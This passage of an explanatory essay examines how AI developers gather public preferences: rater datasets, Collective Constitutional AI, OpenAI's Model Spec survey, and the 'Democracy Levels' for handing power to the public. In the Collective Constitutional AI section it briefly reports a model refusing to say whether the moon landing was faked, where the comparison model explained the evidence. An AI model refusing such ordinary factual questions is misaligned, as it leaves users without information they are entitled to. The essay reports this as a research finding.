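Comparisons also depend on whether raters can recognise errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations. Of the 12 responses that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error. In two cases, the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but a person can want the truth and still choose a false answer because she doesn't recognise the error. Her written request would then be a better guide to what she wants than her choice of answer.

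### Preferences for an answer nobody offered

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether the answers language models write for raters differ enough to reveal what people want. Most of them work at Meta, which develops the Llama models. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater can only choose the one she dislikes least.

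The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was Llama's default answer. The researchers had selected the other three to differ on a particular value, with one at each extreme and one in between.

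The researchers focused on two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to place the answers on both dimensions.

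People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, while almost all the models' English answers were secular and self-expressive. The researchers calculated that only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The other 59% scored as more traditional than any model, more survival-minded, or both.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. The researchers left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American's scores rested on five or six choices. Scores based on so few choices would vary widely even if people hardly differed, whereas each model's scores were averaged over many prompts. The default answer's popularity also shows that many people were happy with what a model would normally write, at least for everyday requests.

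More direct evidence comes from the answers themselves. When the researchers asked a model for four separate answers to a prompt, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average. This is what one would expect if each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional:

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 0.15$$

In the other 85% of cases, a rater with traditional values had no way to show them. The figure for survival values was 30%.

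### Why recruiting more raters does not help

Recruiting more diverse raters cannot reveal a preference for an option that nobody sees. Suppose 100 people compare the full song lyric (output 1) with the masked one (output 2), and 70 choose the full lyric. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the rewards for the two outputs, training minimises

$$L = -70 \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - 30 \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

Suppose the chatbot could also have summarised the verse without quoting it (output 3), and that all 100 people would have liked this best. The reward for the summary, $r_3$, does not appear in the formula, and the dataset would be the same if all 100 had hated the summary. With 10,000 raters instead of 100, the developer could estimate the difference between $r_1$ and $r_2$ ten times more precisely, but would still learn nothing about $r_3$. A real reward model can score any text, including the summary,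 but that score would be a guess based on how people had rated other answers.

More raters help when an option is rare rather than absent and each rater sees a fresh set of answers, because someone will eventually see it. But most raters would still miss it, and this is a wasteful way to find out what people want.

Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, negatively correlated sampling, in which once a set contains one kind of answer, another of that kind is less likely. To do this, they ask one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

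They then tested whether a model could learn each value from different sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts. GPT-4o took the place of the raters and always chose the answer closest to that value. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after direct preference optimization to the same model before it, so 50% means the Llama model learned nothing.

| Value to learn | One model, separate answers | PRISM's own answers, from 21 models | One model, answers written together |
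|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, though the table shows that the methods learned a little. But deliberately varied answers from one model were far more useful than ordinary answers from 21 models. Because the simulated rater held each value with perfect consistency, recruiting human raters would not have fixed the weakness in PRISM's answers. The researchers acknowledge that they have shown an improvement only for these two dimensions.

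This method widens the range of answers, but a model still determines what counts as diverse. Raters cannot write the answer they want, and a community's objection is unlikely to appear in the answers if the model never learned about it.

### How much of the agenda Meta opened

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They paid raters \$28 to \$90 an hour and told them, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

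Raters first judged answers to prompts that the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own prompts about something important to them, such as work, religion or politics. They also wrote every follow-up message. This gave them considerable control over the topics, but Llama wrote all the answers.

The prepared prompts left out politics, human and civil rights, hate speech, misinformation and health. A company has understandable reasons to avoid paying people to discuss these topics. But only the prepared prompts reliably went to many raters, with at least ten judging each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore test rules for settling disputes on questions about itineraries and birthday presents, but they have little such overlap for politics, which appears mainly in conversations that one person started and judged alone.

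Participants had more freedom in an earlier pilot. About 200 people in each country could describe an alternative when none of the prepared answers suited them. They also wrote their own ideal answers to four further prompts and used a platform where participants could vote on one another's answers. These replies helped the researchers choose which two of four value dimensions to study in the main survey. The researchers had drawn up the four themselves, and participants in the main survey could not write their own answers.

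### Residents who chose the criteria

A project in Montreal let participants do more. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations for two years to adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to residents' ideas of a good public space. The organisations included disability groups, women's centres and an LGBTQ+ community centre.

In six workshops, 28 people described what they noticed in pictures of existing places, producing 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and multilingual signs. The researchers and participants merged these into 35, which participants then ranked and refined into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Other participants worked with computer scientists and architects to write 440 prompts for the image generator, and GPT-4o generated about 2,900 more.

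Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of images by moving a slider towards the better one, or leaving it in the middle if they saw no difference. In a trial, they had found it tiring to judge all six criteria at once, so the researchers showed them three at a time. They made 37,710 comparisons, of which 35,510 were used for training and 2,200 for testing. These annotators could influence both the questions and the form.

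Their influence ended when training began. The training method, direct preference optimization, needs one winner per comparison, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria. Suppose the slider runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a wheelchair user gives −0.1 for comfort, −0.1 for invitingness and +1 for accessibility. Her average is about +0.27, in favour of the right image, but the majority vote records that she preferred the left. Her two mild preferences override her strong one, even though no other annotator's ratings are involved.

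Training also ignored the neutral answers, although the dataset preserves them. In the final test, annotators preferred the adapted model about 700 times and the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. The adapted model thus won 70% of the comparisons in which annotators had a preference, but they had no preference in about half of all comparisons. Neutral answers were most common for inclusivity and diversity, which are hard to see in a picture. In a dissertation on the wider project, *The urban right to AI* (2026), Mushkani treats neutrality as a result worth keeping, since it may reflect ambiguity, a trade-off or a conflict of values.

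### Varied outputs and authority over the process

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) later used this project to distinguish two kinds of pluralism. A system has outcome pluralism if it gives varied answers, adapts to different users or reflects the spread of opinion in a population. It has procedural pluralism if the people it affects have authority over how developers frame the problem, which categories and evidence they use, how they combine judgments, and how people can revise or appeal the result. Negatively correlated sampling and most pluralistic reward models aim at outcome pluralism, and a developer could adopt both without giving anyone outside the company authority over these decisions.

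He calls the problem that can remain "ontological flattening". An ontology, in his sense, is a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening means turning a disputed idea into a fixed technical category and then treating that category as neutral. It requires four conditions:

1. The idea is disputed or depends on its context or history.
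2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, measure or rule for combining answers.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears or becomes noise.
4. The people affected have no real standing to challenge or revise the choice.

Every AI system has to simplify, and Mushkani accepts this when developers limit and explain the simplification, keep a record of dissent, and give people a way to revise or appeal it. This makes flattening different from ordinary bias. Better data may correct a biased classifier that calls a safe street unsafe, but better data on a single "safe" label will not settle a disagreement among residents about whether safety means more police or fewer.

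The Montreal project meets the first two conditions. It partly meets the third, because the published data keep the separate criteria and neutral answers but the training targets do not. The evidence on the fourth is incomplete. Participants helped choose the criteria, but Mushkani describes their long-term authority over revisions and use as partial or unknown. By his test, the project risks flattening but is not a clear example of it.

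Participants had less say over what was asked in his other two cases. In one, 12 people rated 60 locations on 20 streets for inclusivity, and a model extended their ratings to about 45,000 street images. The model tended to give higher ratings to places that looked attractive, but participants had also linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging. In the other, the researchers set 30 categories before testing how well seven AI models described 100 urban scenes. On some categories, the 12 human annotators disagreed more than chance would predict. People have no agreed answer for those categories, so a model cannot be right or wrong about them in the usual sense.

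Mushkani is assessing his own projects. He says so, presents them as illustrations and acknowledges that he may have chosen cases that fit his theory. His willingness to criticise his own work counts in his favour, but it doesn't replace an independent check. The cases show that participants can help choose the categories and still have no say in how training uses them, but they don't establish how often this happens or that more procedural pluralism would produce better public spaces.

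### The case for fixed questions

Developers have good reasons to ask everyone the same questions. When two people rate the same answers to the same prompt, developers can learn something about the raters from how their ratings differ. If each person writes their own prompt, as PRISM's participants did, the difference may come from the topic or the quality of the answers. Methods for combining preferences also work best when many people have judged the same options.

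Fixed questions also give more precise results. If 1,000 people answer one yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If their answers are spread evenly over 100 questions they wrote themselves, each question gets ten answers and the margin is about 31 points. A developer could learn that someone cares about a topic, but very little about how opinion on it is divided.

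Open questions also miss views that people hold but don't think to mention. About 85% of PRISM's participants wrote nothing about whether a model should seem human, and a direct question would have reached them all. Some people with no opinion would also have answered, but repeating the question can help identify those answers.

Participation also takes researchers a lot of work. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had about 60,000 words to code, and two people still agreed only moderately on what the text meant. The Montreal project needed 11 workshops and 34 interviews over two years for one city. It takes up participants' time too, and Mushkani warns that communities can tire of consultation, especially when nobody pays them.

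These are strong arguments for giving everyone the same questions, but they do not show that the developer should write them. Ratings are just as comparable when residents choose the criteria, as long as everyone uses the same ones. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, for example, each of the 60 prompts received about 1,000 answers per country. If participants in the pilot had nominated ten of those prompts, the researchers would have asked ten fewer of their own questions, but each prompt would still have received as many answers, and the results for the other 50 would have been just as precise.

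### What a developer could open

A developer can open much of the agenda before a round of rating begins and then keep it fixed until the round ends.

| Part of the agenda | How raters could influence it | What would stay comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | A first group nominates some of the prompts | Everyone in the main round rates the same prompts |
| Answers | Raters can choose "none of these" and write their own; the best go into the next round | Everyone sees the same answers within a round |
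| Criteria | Affected people choose what raters should judge | Everyone uses the same criteria |
| Conditions | Raters state rules such as "only on request", and the developer turns common ones into pairs of prompts | Everyone judges the same pairs |
| Excluded topics | The developer publishes the list and its reasons, and raters can object | The list changes only between rounds |

The "none of these" option would probably be the cheapest change. It wouldn't reveal what the missing answer was, but if 40% of raters chose it, the developer would know that the ranking of the other answers meant little. Written answers would cost more because someone has to read them. A developer could have a language model sort them first, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that their model applied labels more liberally than the human coder did, so people would need to check its labels.

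Preserving what raters have already said would also take little effort. Mushkani suggests training a separate part of the model for each criterion and reporting how often people were neutral. In Montreal, this would have preserved the wheelchair user's strong preference on accessibility, but someone would still have had to decide how much it should count against comfort.

Some kinds of openness make ratings harder to compare. If raters could change the criteria halfway through, the earlier and later ratings would measure different things. A developer would also need to repeat some questions between rounds to track changes in opinion. If raters wrote all their own prompts, their ratings would lack the overlap that makes fixed questions useful, so Community Alignment's mix of shared and personal prompts is a sensible compromise.

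The people who decide what raters are asked also need some claim to that role. In Montreal, a city of about two million, 28 people supplied the concepts that 18 annotators later applied. The 28 came through local organisations with first-hand knowledge of exclusion, which is a good reason to listen to them, but other residents had not chosen them to decide what "inclusive" should mean. A company setting questions for users in dozens of countries would face a harder version of this problem. It could choose the people who set the questions by lot, invite organisations to add what they had missed, and let the raters reject questions as well as answer them.

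## Whether the answers bind the developer

Even if raters wrote every question, the developer could read their answers and change nothing. Their input is advisory unless the developer has committed in advance to act on their answers, even those it dislikes.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale between the two, called the Democracy Levels. They based it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. Here, control passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that needs nobody's approval, to a democratic process. They count a process as democratic if participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage of the decision, as they are in elections and citizens' assemblies. Five functions can pass to the democratic process, and each level transfers one more than the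 level below. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Function that passes to the democratic process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informing | People make recommendations, and the company interprets them as it wishes |
| 2 | Specifying | People write the rules, and the company applies them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand |
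| 3 | Binding | The company has no veto, though an agreed procedure may find a rule infeasible |
| 4 | Initiating | A binding process starts automatically when some condition is met |
| 5 | Metagovernance | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

A company can give people different levels of influence over different decisions. It can also limit the authority it gives them, for instance by making a panel's rules binding for only two years.

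The levels measure only how much power the developer has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether the process is good enough to hold that power, including whether participants are representative and well informed and whether outsiders can follow what happened. Power and quality do not always go together. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advisory, which is level 1. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they are also at level 1.

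### Where paid rating falls

Ovadya and colleagues do not place paid rating on their scale, but by their definitions it almost certainly belongs at level 0 or 1. When contractors apply a company's own standard, as InstructGPT's mostly did, the decision stays at level 0 because the contractors have no collective decision to take part in. A project that asks a diverse pool of raters for their own opinions reaches level 1 at most, because the developer chooses when to start it, sets the task and decides what the results mean.

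Paid preference rating does not reach level 2, where the developer must implement the result unless it uses a veto procedure that it fixed beforehand. Ratings do enter training more directly than a panel's report would, since nobody has to interpret a rater's click before the reward model learns from it, but a developer that buys ratings is free to discard them. Recruiting more varied raters improves the quality of the process but does not raise its level.

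### Rules from focus groups

STELA, a Google DeepMind project that Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, used discussion instead of rating. Its 44 participants met in small focus groups to work out norms for AI systems, and they could argue with one another and state norms in their own words.

According to Peter and Devlin, the researchers then merged what the groups had said into a single set of general rules. One states that a system "should not pretend to know the user personally". Peter and Devlin doubt that such rules suit every use. A companion program that has talked to someone for a year does know them in a sense, and a participant who had that program in mind might have wanted an exception. Merging the groups' views could remove a disagreement that remained after the discussion.

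On Ovadya and colleagues' scale STELA is at level 1, since its participants could only advise.

### A constitution by public vote

Collective Constitutional AI, a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, went further, since researchers trained a model on what the public had written. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. The researchers also left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data.

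Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

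The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, which was true of a chatbot in 2023. But this meant that participants never got to decide whether an AI system should report its users, which is also a question of values and becomes a practical one as soon as an assistant can send an email.

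To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus,

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where $G$ is the set of groups and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with the statement. Multiplying the probabilities means that strong support in one group cannot make up for weak support in the other. The statements that entered the constitution scored about 0.723 or more.

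Suppose the larger group is twice the size of the smaller. If 86% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes. If 99% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller agree, the statement has the support of about 88% of all participants, but it scores only 0.64 and fails. A statement always fails if fewer than 72% of either group agree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the project as a more democratic kind of alignment but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule, which understates how much agreement the formula requires.

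The formula protects people who vote differently on many subjects, but not a small community that differs only on the one subject that concerns it. The sorting does not find such a community. Suppose it makes up 3% of each of two groups, and all its members object to a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores $0.97^2$, or about 0.94, and passes easily.

Requiring consensus also leaves the hardest questions unanswered. If one group wants a chatbot to mask slurs and the other calls masking censorship, neither principle passes and the constitution has no rule on masking. Such conflict was less common than one might expect, with a gap of 75 percentage points between the shares agreeing and disagreeing on the median statement. Where principles that did pass conflicted, the researchers left the trade-off to the model.

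Huang and colleagues made several other choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as Anthropic's did, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. They merged similar statements by hand and rewrote each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several researchers did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues list these decisions and say each one could weaken the claim that the principles represent the public's view.

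### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness.

About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

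Paid raters then compared the two models and found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher. This small lead is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons and was only just statistically significant. The published table labels this score "harmfulness", but in the text it is called "harmlessness" and a higher score is better.

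When Huang and colleagues gave the models questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model matched the answers of every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. They think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion, having learned from the public to be impartial. People can want a chatbot that does not share their views, so the public would not necessarily choose a model that resembles it.

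The model with the public's constitution answered some questions that the model with Anthropic's constitution avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's refused to answer. Differences like this suggest that the principles had an effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

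The public's influence on that model was almost entirely limited to an experiment. Peter and Devlin, citing a document Anthropic published in 2024, report that the company adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Ovadya and colleagues, citing Anthropic documentation from 2025, also report that only one clause was used in training a deployed model. The figure is credible because both papers rely on the company's own publications, though neither quotes the relevant passage.

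About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, so its products followed many of them, but not because of the vote. Several dozen of the ideas were new, and by these accounts one of them reached a product.

Ovadya and colleagues say the project was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. They add that it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 if it had also committed to adopting them. Anthropic could have made both changes with the same participants, website and votes.

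### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concerns rules for products in use. The company publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and wanted to know whether people agreed with it. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language.

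OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 prompts, chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers written by models, explained their choice and scored some ready-made criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec. They could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw these (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Unlike a statement on Polis, a criterion written by a participant therefore could not win support from others.

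To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers using the document. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the wording of the Model Spec.

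OpenAI drafted amendments in two ways. In the first, it used a language model to look for patterns in the disagreements, propose new wording and test whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a language model checked against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method had missed.

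The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, products already in development and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives examples:

| Subject | What participants favored | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
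| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Reworded the rule to allow it whatever the topic, politician or party, while still banning manipulation that exploits the traits of a person or group |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Postponed, although it fitted OpenAI's existing intentions, until it had done more research and built safeguards |

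Participants never voted on the proposed amendments. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and accepts that its wording of the amendments may not match what participants meant. It could have asked many of them, since 685 later returned to rank new answers for Hitzig and colleagues' study.

OpenAI's staff approve all changes to the Model Spec, including those the public has asked for. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It describes collective alignment as a way of gathering public feedback. In another publication that year, OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI systems should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input". OpenAI asked the public for input in 2025, but the deliberation it describes took place among its staff.

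### Who could object afterwards

Participants in the three projects controlled different things, but none of the projects gave them the last word.

| | STELA | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants controlled | Their arguments and the norms they suggested | The statements they wrote and their votes | Their rankings, reasons and written criteria |
| What the organisers kept | Merging the norms into rules, and any use of them | Moderation, the cut-off, the final wording and any use in products | The prompts, the interpretation of the answers and approval of every change |
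| How anyone could object | Peter and Devlin mention no appeal | A feedback form | Public comment on the Model Spec |
| Democracy Level | 1 | Arguably 1 | 1 |

A feedback form lets people complain, but nobody has to answer, and the person who reads the complaint may be the one who made the decision. Someone who supported tailored political content could read OpenAI's reason for declining it and send in a reply, but had no right to appeal for a second decision. People who hadn't taken part in the survey but would be affected by the rule had no such right either.

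OpenAI's participants were still better placed than ordinary raters. The company published their data and an account of what it had declined, so an outsider can compare the two. A rater whose batch a developer has discarded will probably never hear about it. Yet a project that asks raters for their own opinions can also be at level 1, so the level alone doesn't show this difference. Ovadya and colleagues would record it under legibility, which is how open a process is to inspection by outsiders.

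### Whether advice is enough

Defenders of advisory input can point to real effects. OpenAI changed a rule that applies to a very large number of users, and one principle from about 1,000 Americans went into a commercial model. Without the exercises, these changes might never have happened. Insisting on binding power from the start could also mean that companies ask nobody, and Ovadya and colleagues prefer to compare an organisation with its own past rather than with an ideal.

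The objection is that this kind of influence lasts only as long as the developer wishes. Anthropic could remove the public's principle from its next model, and OpenAI could restore the old wording at its next review. Neither would need a reason or anyone's consent. More generally, the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Ovadya and colleagues cite, considers people dominated when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind.

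It would be unfair to expect a developer to keep its rules permanently, since elected governments often repeal each other's laws. But a government that reverses a popular law has to face the same voters again, while a company that reverses a rule faces customers, investors and the press, who may care about other things. People can see when a published rule is reversed, which discourages reversals but doesn't prevent them. This visibility is a reason to prefer a written Model Spec to preferences encoded only in a reward model.

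Cases where the developer and the public disagree matter most for deciding between these positions. Advisory and binding input lead to the same rule when the developer already agrees with the public or finds its reasons persuasive. They differ only when the developer has listened and still disagrees. In the clearest such case, tailored political content, OpenAI's view prevailed.

OpenAI may well have been right. Its participants judged single conversations, so they had no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent individually tailored messages to millions of people. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving power to a weak process can commit an organisation to a bad decision, and OpenAI's survey was weak for this purpose, as the company more or less admits. If the result had been binding, about 1,000 people who had not discussed the question could have exposed everyone else, who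 had no vote, to a new kind of political targeting.

This is a good reason for OpenAI not to have bound itself to that survey, but it doesn't justify never binding itself to any, because OpenAI designed the survey. A developer that shows people isolated examples, gives them no expert evidence or time to debate, and then sets their answers aside as ill-considered is itself responsible for that flaw. OpenAI describes the project as a first step and says that more consequential changes will need deeper methods. In its account of the project, OpenAI does not promise to hand over any decisions once it has those methods.

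Level 2 would deal with much of the difficulty. Before a survey begins, the developer would publish which rules are open to change, how much support a change needs and on what grounds it may refuse. Suppose OpenAI had set the threshold at two-thirds of a well-briefed panel and allowed itself a veto for serious risks to people outside the panel. It could still have refused tailored political content, but only by showing that the refusal fitted the ground it had announced, and an independent reviewer could have checked this. A postponement like the one on erotica could have come with a deadline.

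Such a promise is only as reliable as the means of enforcing it. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish a company's commitment to follow a decision from its technical and legal ability to bind itself. A new chief executive can withdraw a publicly stated commitment, but would find it harder to escape a clause in the company's charter or a contract with an outside body. A technology company can hand over some decisions, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. The board can overrule Meta on a single post, but Meta chose to let it only advise on the policy behind the ruling.

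It is less clear why a company would go further. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power over a few critical matters would hurt it less than regulation, a forced break-up or the loss of public trust, and could settle controversies on which its own staff are deadlocked. A company that expects none of these problems has little reason to act on such predictions. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or run democratic processes, and two work for Meta.

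Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. A chatbot's tone meets none of these conditions, so a survey is enough. The song lyric is a closer call. The people the slur refers to cannot opt out of what a chatbot tells others, but a single quoted line may do little harm. Rules on political persuasion meet all three conditions. A careless vote is also most dangerous there, so a panel with binding power over these rules would need to represent the people the messages target and hear from experts before deciding.
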